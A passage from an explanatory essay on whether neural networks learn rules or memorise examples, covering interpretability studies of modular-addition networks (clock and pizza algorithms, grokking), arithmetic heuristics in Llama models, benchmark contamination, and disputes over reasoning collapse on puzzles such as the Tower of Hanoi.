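These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is two steps around the circle. The full sum is 462.9°, which points in the same direction, so the network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer gets cos 0° = 1, and its neighbours on the circle get 0.62.

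With p = 113 the neighbours are so close that they would score 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adds up the scores. On the circle with frequency k, each step is k times as long. For p = 7 there are three different circles, and the scores for 5 + 4 come out like this:

| Circles used | Score for 2 | For 1 and 3 | For 0 and 4 | For 5 and 6 |
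|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| k = 1, 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| k = 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The network with p = 113 relied on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

### Removing and replacing parts

Nanda and colleagues checked this by measuring the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

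They also found that the hidden units influence the answer almost entirely through ten patterns of activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The loss halved when they kept only those ten patterns, and rose to 5.27 when they removed them and kept the rest. That is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

For the substitution test, they fitted a single-frequency formula to each hidden unit. The formulas described 433 of the 512 units well. Replacing the outputs of all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change accuracy.

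This is strong evidence, although the explanation isn't complete. It leaves out 79 hidden units, and a sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The remaining 5% is probably mostly noise, since the network does better without much of it.

### Progress before the jump

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them earlier in training. They measured how well the network did using only these frequencies, and how well it did on its training questions without them.

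For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network fitted its training questions without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly, while its loss on test questions hardly changed. The memorised answers faded and test accuracy jumped only after that. In this network, grokking was the late, visible part of a gradual change. However, nobody could have used these measurements to forecast the jump, because they depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses.

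### Clock and pizza

Other networks with perfect accuracy seem to add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the procedure described above the "clock". It has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in the input counts. With p = 59, the researchers trained some transformers normally and others with attention fixed so that every position counted equally. The transformers with fixed attention also learned the task, but apparently by averaging the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

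In the example with p = 7, the midpoint between 5 and 4 is at 231.4°. Doubling that angle gives 462.9°, or 102.9°, which is again the angle for the answer 2. The midpoint for 0 + 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 51.4°, and doubling it also gives 102.9°. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices like a pizza. A network can double an angle t without multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary hidden units can easily compute absolute values.

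The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart. The score for the right answer should therefore shrink in proportion to

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|

Zhong and colleagues tested this prediction by keeping one circle at a time. With only its main circle, the pizza network got 32.8% of questions right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The full pizza network avoids these errors because pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores on single circles, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

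However, only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The researchers left these for later work, so most of their networks remained unexplained even on this simple task.

### Are these really different procedures?

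Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. They looked at all the hidden units of one frequency together, right after the two inputs are combined. A clock should produce a ring there, because every sum is a point on the circle. Instead, both networks produced a filled disc, as averaging does. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in trained networks.

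If they are right, the explanation by Nanda and colleagues needs correcting at the step where the two angles are combined. The circles, the five frequencies and the final comparison of angles are not in dispute. The clock and pizza networks may still differ in degree. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the right answer's score depends on the difference between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means it doesn't depend on the difference at all. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network scored 0.85.

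McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all these networks as versions of one method. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime like 113 can't be split into smaller factors this way, but each circle can still narrow the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on it. With enough circles, only one number belongs to every group. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for one answer to stand out clearly grows only like the logarithm of p.

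At this level of description, the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm carried out in different ways. So whether two networks use the same procedure depends partly on how detailed the description is.

### The same features without a neural network

Kernel methods do badly on modular addition when their measure of similarity is fixed. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) describes a kernel method that lets this measure change. The method first fits the training examples exactly. It then calculates how strongly the fitted function responds to small changes in each part of the input, rescales the input so the influential parts count for more, and fits the examples again. It has no layers of units and doesn't adjust weights in small steps.

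With p = 61, training accuracy was 100% from the first round. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose quickly to 100%. Meanwhile, the table of numbers used for rescaling gradually developed diagonal stripes. Each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place, so the connection between two numbers depends only on how far apart they are around the circle (or, in some versions, on their sum). Mallinar and colleagues found the same stripes in ordinary neural networks trained on the task. When they gave a plain kernel method random stripes at the start, it learned modular addition easily.

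They also give theoretical evidence that a kernel method with such stripes carries out the circle procedure. So this solution probably comes more from the symmetry of the task than from anything specific to neural networks. Raising a by one and lowering b by one never changes the answer, and waves around a circle are a natural way to represent this symmetry. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of periodic features in an image generator that learned to add.

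### Does an unfamiliar procedure count as the rule?

The program that produced the labels added two whole numbers and took a remainder, without using cosines. Strictly speaking, the network found a different procedure that gives the same answers.

It still seems right to say that the network learned the rule. It was trained on 30% of the pairs and answered nearly all the others correctly. It needs to store a position for each of the 113 numbers on each of five circles, instead of 12,769 separate answers, and this storage grows with p, while a full table grows with p². People also add in different ways, and someone who adds 99 by adding 100 and subtracting 1 can still add.

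An unfamiliar procedure is harder to recognise, though. Earlier analyses of networks trained on modular multiplication found waves of every frequency, which suggested a messier procedure than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was a result of how researchers had ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, and numbers can be multiplied by adding their places in this list. The number 2 is second and 6 is third, so their product is the fifth number, 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the numbers were ordered in this way, the multiplication network was found to use a few clear frequencies and to add places around a circle. A failure to find a rule may therefore mean only that researchers looked at the network in the wrong way.

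### Arithmetic by many partial heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their internal workings look less orderly. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reported mainly on Llama3-8B, which reads every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol. For the question 226 − 68, one unit responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as the first number being even. Each of these units slightly raises the model's score for the correct answer, 158.

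About 200 units in each of the upper 16 layers, or 1.5% of the units in those layers, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. For each operation, 91% of these units matched at least one heuristic on the team's list. Removing all the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions where that heuristic should apply. Accuracy fell less on other questions.

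The heuristics clearly matter, but counting them doesn't tell us when the model will fail. Nikankin and colleagues expected it to fail on questions that too few heuristics covered. Instead, the questions it got wrong had more heuristic units on average than those it got right, though the units' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

Llama3-8B may also differ less from the small networks than it seems to. A unit for results between 150 and 180 and a unit for even results together narrow the answer to the even numbers in that range, much as the circles described by McCracken and colleagues narrow it by overlapping. But the groups in the small networks are regular and together cover every question, while those in Llama3-8B are patchy.

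Later work has mostly tested whether the same units do arithmetic in different settings. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and computer code, and found a core of units shared across all three forms. When a model got a question right in one form and wrong in another, they copied the activity of the shared units from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the errors.

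That shows that the models encode their answers internally in much the same way in all three forms. It is weaker evidence of how they calculate, because the answer can already be read from the layers the team copied, so the copying may simply have carried the answer across. Naganna and colleagues also list rival accounts, including one with separate pathways for coarse and fine-grained processing of numbers and one in which the calculation relies on the geometry of the number representations. Each account could describe part of the mechanism.

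The Llama-3 models are also much less capable than the best current models. Evidence on newer models comes mostly from their answers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that larger language models were better at long addition but still had no reliable procedure for it, and that a simple calculator did far better, especially beyond 50 digits.

### Several rules in one network

A real system has to handle many rules. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, studied this with number sequences in which each value depends on the two before it:

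next = a₁ × last + a₂ × second last, modulo 127

Starting from 1 and 2, the rule (1, 1) gives 3, 5, 8, and the rule (2, 3) gives 7, 20, 61. In one version of the task, a tag before each value identifies the rule to use. In another, each sequence follows one rule and the network has to infer which. Tags made the task much easier. A two-layer transformer learned ten rules with tags, but only two without them when it trained on all the rules together.

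The first two values and the rule determine the rest of a valid sequence, so a network could predict later values from the start of the sequence without ever applying the rule to recent ones. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave networks six random numbers followed by two numbers that obeyed one of two rules. Five networks trained without tags continued with that rule at least 98% of the time. In the version with tags, they made every value random, and all four networks still applied the tagged rule to the last two values every time.

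The result changed when some values were hidden during training. Two of four networks then applied the rule (1, 1) to the last two values in only 29% and 59% of cases, although they always applied (2, 3) to them. They had probably learned to use older values too, which helps when a recent one is missing.

Rules that use three earlier values gave a clearer case. If each value is the sum of the previous three, then it also equals

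2 × last − fourth last

because the last value is itself the sum of the three before it. The sequence 1, 1, 1, 3, 5, 9 fits both formulas. The second needs only two values, but it can't predict the fourth number in a sequence, since it has to look back four places. Networks tended to learn short formulas of this kind and then failed on the first prediction. When Chen and colleagues made errors on that prediction count 40 times as much, the networks used the original rule throughout.

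On valid sequences, accuracy after the first prediction could not distinguish the two formulas. The researchers therefore used random inputs again, on which the formulas give different answers, and solved for the coefficients that best matched the network's output.

The critical training-set size for a rule also depended on what else was in the training set. With 30% of the examples for one rule and none for a second, a network learned the first rule, but adding 5% of the second rule's examples made it fail to learn the first. In another case, 30% of a rule's examples were too few on their own, but adding 50% of the other rule's examples let the network learn it. Most of these results come from a single random seed, though a check with four seeds showed the same kind of reversal.

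### What inspection can miss

Chen and colleagues also tried to tell from the networks' internal activity which of two rules a sequence followed. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the units' activity. The probe worked well on the second layer of two-layer networks. On a one-layer network it did no better than guessing, yet a network of that design continued sequences with the right rule at least 99.5% of the time. That network must have distinguished the rules in a form that the probe couldn't detect. Attention patterns can mislead in the opposite way, since the networks attended to early values that they didn't need for their predictions.

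Different teams may also find different procedures in the same kind of network. McCracken and colleagues describe two teams that trained networks to combine permutations under identical conditions. One team concluded that the networks used a general version of the circle procedure, while the other found a procedure based on sorting the permutations into groups. Removal tests can't always settle the disagreement, because two explanations may agree on which parts of the network matter.

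The strictest way to check an explanation is to turn it into a proof of the network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The crudest such proof runs the network on every input. A good explanation allows a shorter proof because it shows which inputs can be handled together. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much, the guaranteed accuracy is far below the real one, so the result also measures the explanation's quality.

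*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses explanations of how networks work to prove guarantees about their performance. The networks are one-layer transformers that use only attention and find the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle to going further was the small part of the weights that the explanation treats as noise. Proving a guarantee requires assuming that the errors from this noise always combine in the worst possible way, and over many steps that assumption can make the guarantee useless.

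For modular addition, testing every possible input shows whether a network always answers correctly, but not whether it uses the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a stored table. Proofs based on a network's weights would be most valuable for tasks with too many inputs to test, but those tasks usually need much larger networks than the ones for which such proofs exist.

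## How does the question stand for large language models?

For modular addition, we can write out all 9,409 questions and mark the ones that occurred in training. We can't do this for a large language model, which learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, trained on up to 36 trillion pieces, called tokens. Nobody has a complete list of the school maths problems in that text, so researchers can't compute how many table entries the text covers or how much it overlaps with a test.

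When a large language model scores highly on a test, the first explanation to rule out is *contamination*, which means that test questions, or close variants of them, were in the training data. This is hard to avoid because people post well-known tests online with the solutions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible sign of it. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025.

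### Can a model finish the question from memory?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination more directly. They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models completed it word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
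| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when shown only the first 60% of each question. It can't have worked out most of these answers, because the missing part often contains what the question asks for. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, it did this for only 2% of questions.

A low completion rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because the method detects only questions that a model has memorised word for word. A model may have trained on a translation or a reworded copy and still fail to reproduce the original.

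These results help explain a strange finding about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts questions and a program adjusts its weights to make rewarded answers more likely. Earlier studies had reported that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score rose when they rewarded answers by coin flip, but the same method didn't help Llama.

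Some of the gain came from Qwen getting used to the questions' chat layout during further training. This version of Qwen had never trained on that layout, which lowered its starting score. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for the rest of the gain. Either the random rewards brought out memorised answers, or Qwen was so good at maths that almost any further training helped.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, such as long chains of fractions and squares. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily on problems of five and ten steps and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

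Wu and colleagues also suggest how random rewards could bring out a memorised answer. The training method discourages any token's probability from moving more than 20% up or down in one update. A token that already has a probability of 85% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 102%, so the limits can only push it back up after a fall. A token at 50% can reach either limit, so it gets no such one-sided push. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already nearly sure of, which for a memorised question is the stored answer.

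The comparison is imperfect because the new problems were bare calculations with partial credit for close answers, while MATH-500 consists mostly of worded problems whose answers are marked right or wrong. New worded problems would have made a fairer control. Still, together with the completion test, the results make contamination the most likely explanation.

### Changing the questions

Researchers can also alter a known question so that a memorised answer no longer fits. In the best-known example, GSM-Symbolic, a team at Apple took 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems, and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the team concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

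Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of these models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy in only eight. That is more than the one in 20 we would expect by chance, so the effect is probably real for some models, but it is much less general than the original conclusion suggests.

The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, although the Apple team had written that the range did not increase significantly. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. One of the eight, phi-2, did worse on the new versions when it calculated the answers itself, but not when it wrote a short program to calculate them. It apparently chose the right operations but made arithmetic errors. Only two models gave results for which the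 researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original questions to compare against. All 20 models were also fairly small and are now old. The re-analysis shows that the original evidence was weak, but it doesn't show that these models could reason.

Later tests involve different compromises. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new versions of questions but keeps the original answers, so nobody has to work out new ones. However, a model that recognises the original question can still answer correctly from memory. *PHYRD* (2026) applies the idea to theoretical physics, with 63 problems that ask for a published result and 43 that change the conditions. Its creators plan to keep adding problems from new research.

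Logic puzzles are good for testing whether a language model has learned the rule or memorised examples, because a tiny change can reverse the answer. On an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, Ann says of herself and Ben, "We are both knaves." She must be a knave, since a knight couldn't say that, and Ben must be a knight. If she says instead, "At least one of us is a knave", then she is a knight and Ben is a knave. A model that copied the answer from the first puzzle would get both people wrong.

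*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses puzzles of this kind to put a number on memorisation:

(share of puzzles solved) × (share of the solved puzzles that the model gets wrong after a small change)

A model that solves all the original puzzles scores 0 if it also solves all the changed versions and 1 if it solves none of them. After further training on such puzzles, models solved nearly all of their training puzzles but did much worse on slightly changed versions. They also got better at puzzles they had never seen, so, as in the small networks trained on wrong answers, memorising did not prevent them from learning something more general.

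### Problems that nobody has published

The cleanest way to avoid contamination is to test models on new problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. The models could write and run programs, and were tested with and without web search.

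| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Progress here has been fast. Twenty months earlier, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that the benchmark's research-level problems were mostly unsolved.

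Web search made little difference, even though many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of that literature. But the formulas alone don't give the answers. One problem requires adapting a calculation about a kind of black hole from five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. With web search available, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake we would expect from a system that answers by similarity to a past case. GPT-6 Astra adapted them correctly.

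Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools while solving their own problems. But in several cases where GPT-6 Astra first seemed wrong, the error turned out to be in the expert's solution. A model with access to that solution would probably have repeated the error.

Each model attempted each problem only once in each condition. If the 50 problems were a random sample of their kind, one failure would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 9%. Every problem also had a definite answer that someone already knew how to reach. Choosing a good question is a different skill, and Chandra and colleagues think models are still poor at it.

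### What solutions to open problems add

No training set can contain an answer that nobody knows. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes this as solving a famous open problem in one shot. Later that year, AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and in November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers.

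A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, found with the AI model Fable, is particularly useful evidence. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is very quick to check and very unlikely to be found by brute force. So neither memory nor blind search is a good explanation of how it was found.

These results refute the view that language models can only repeat answers or copy from similar examples. The models may still have relied heavily on memorised methods, as human mathematicians do. The results also don't show how often the models succeed, because failed attempts usually aren't reported. An unreliable system can produce a correct proof if it makes many attempts and a reliable checker rejects the wrong ones.

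Outside mathematics, it can be hard to establish that a result is new. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude, searching DNA databases, had found an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic said that Claude doesn't train on users' conversations. This doubt hardly arises for a problem that mathematicians have publicly failed to solve for decades.

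### Right once, or right every time?

A model that can solve an open problem may still get very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people can answer easily, in groups of four closely related versions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right across repeated tries and related versions, their average fell to 85.8%. Much of such a drop comes simply from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time.

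The same five models got at least one right answer in every group, so they didn't completely lack the ability. They may make occasional mistakes, or they may fail on a particular version every time, like the network that learned > instead of ≥.

The exam is also partly a test of visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Additional reasoning helped much less with those than with questions about text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues also chose the original questions because at least one model had already got them wrong. The scores therefore show that even the best models are unreliable on some easy tasks, but they aren't a good estimate of how often a model misapplies a simple rule.

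### Does reasoning collapse on larger puzzles?

Occasional slips matter more when a task has many steps. This was the background to a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves required.

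The models did well with few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and soon reached zero. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room to write much more. Including the solution procedure in the question didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply makes three main objections:

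- Writing out every move takes a lot of text, and some models stopped early and explained that they were doing so to avoid a long answer.
- Another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet models that failed to solve these cases scored zero.
- When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small.

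In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. But they pointed out that models were already failing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On the eight-disk tower, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, all 255 moves take about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The length limit therefore can't explain the failures at eight disks, and neither can stopping early, because the models made illegal moves.

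Lawsen was right that some of the river puzzles were impossible, and excluding them changed the results. According to The Decoder, a Spanish team repeated the study with only solvable river puzzles and found that models reliably solved even large ones, though the models still had trouble with some of moderate difficulty.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as solving the puzzle. Lawsen argues that a correct program shows that the model understands the solution. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student using software in an exam that tests integration by hand. They add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. A correct program for the Tower of Hanoi could be memorised, so it is weak evidence that the model could have worked out the procedure. It does show that the model can state the rule correctly.

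### A sudden collapse can come from small errors

Why would a model that has the procedure fail to carry it out? Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small errors accumulate. At each step, the model should attend to only a few of the symbols in front of it, but a little of its attention goes to the others. Over a long text these disturbances add up, and when the total crosses a threshold the model writes a wrong symbol. In a simple case of their theory, the chance of completing a task of length c without an error is

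1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures how noisy the model is. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at some length. If its errors were independent from step to step, it would succeed 98% of the time at twice that length and 90% at ten times. Under this formula, it succeeds only 68% of the time at twice the length, 25% at four times and about 5% at ten times. The model's method never changes, but on a graph the result looks like a collapse.

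Raju and Netrapalli compared the general formula with results from about 200,000 questions on eight tasks. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the disks scrambled labels, so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and supplied a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, in a pattern that fit the formula well.

The formula failed completely in one case, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers made this model follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, its results fitted the formula. They suspect it normally uses different methods for sums of different lengths, which would be consistent with the partial heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found inside smaller models. A good fit with two adjustable numbers shows that a sudden drop in accuracy is poor evidence of missing reasoning, but it doesn't prove that accumulated noise is the cause.

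In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond some level of difficulty. They take this as evidence that the models rely on heuristics, reasoning that heuristics would fail abruptly and genuine algorithms would fail gradually. But they also point out that small error rates add up over many steps. A model that used the right rule throughout but made a mistake on one move in a thousand would solve the Tower of Hanoi 97% of the time with five disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve, so its accuracy would also seem to collapse.

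If the errors are mostly slips, repeating each step and comparing the results should remove them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and chooses each move by a vote among repeated runs of a model. With 20 disks, it completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Voting works only if the right move is the most common answer, so the model must have applied the rule correctly to single moves most of the time. However, the system's designers had divided up the task, which is part of solving a long problem.

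Newer models have replaced the ones in all these puzzle studies, so the studies are weak evidence of how many disks today's best models could manage unaided. The question matters less in ordinary use, because current systems can write and run a program, as the models in *TheoPhysEval* did.

### Stating a concept and misapplying it

Some models fail at the Tower of Hanoi even when given the procedure, which is one example of a wider gap between stating a rule and using it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this gap is common and undermines many tests. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

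The argument starts from exams for people, where a few well-chosen questions can show that a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can explain that a poem's first and third lines should rhyme, as should its second and fourth, can nearly always tell whether a given poem fits. A model might explain this perfectly and then complete the poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that a model understands.

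The best reply is that explaining a concept and applying it are separate tasks, and a model can fail to apply a concept for reasons unrelated to the concept itself. Rhyme, for example, is harder for language models because they work with written tokens and don't hear the words. People also fail to apply rules they can explain when a task is long or tedious. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* takes the Apple results as a serious blow to language models, but grants that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. We wouldn't conclude from those mistakes that these people misunderstand the rules.

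This reply works for scattered mistakes, but less well if a model defines a concept correctly and misapplies it in the same way each time on short, easy examples. We would doubt that a student who did this had understood the definition, and it is reasonable to doubt that a model has too.
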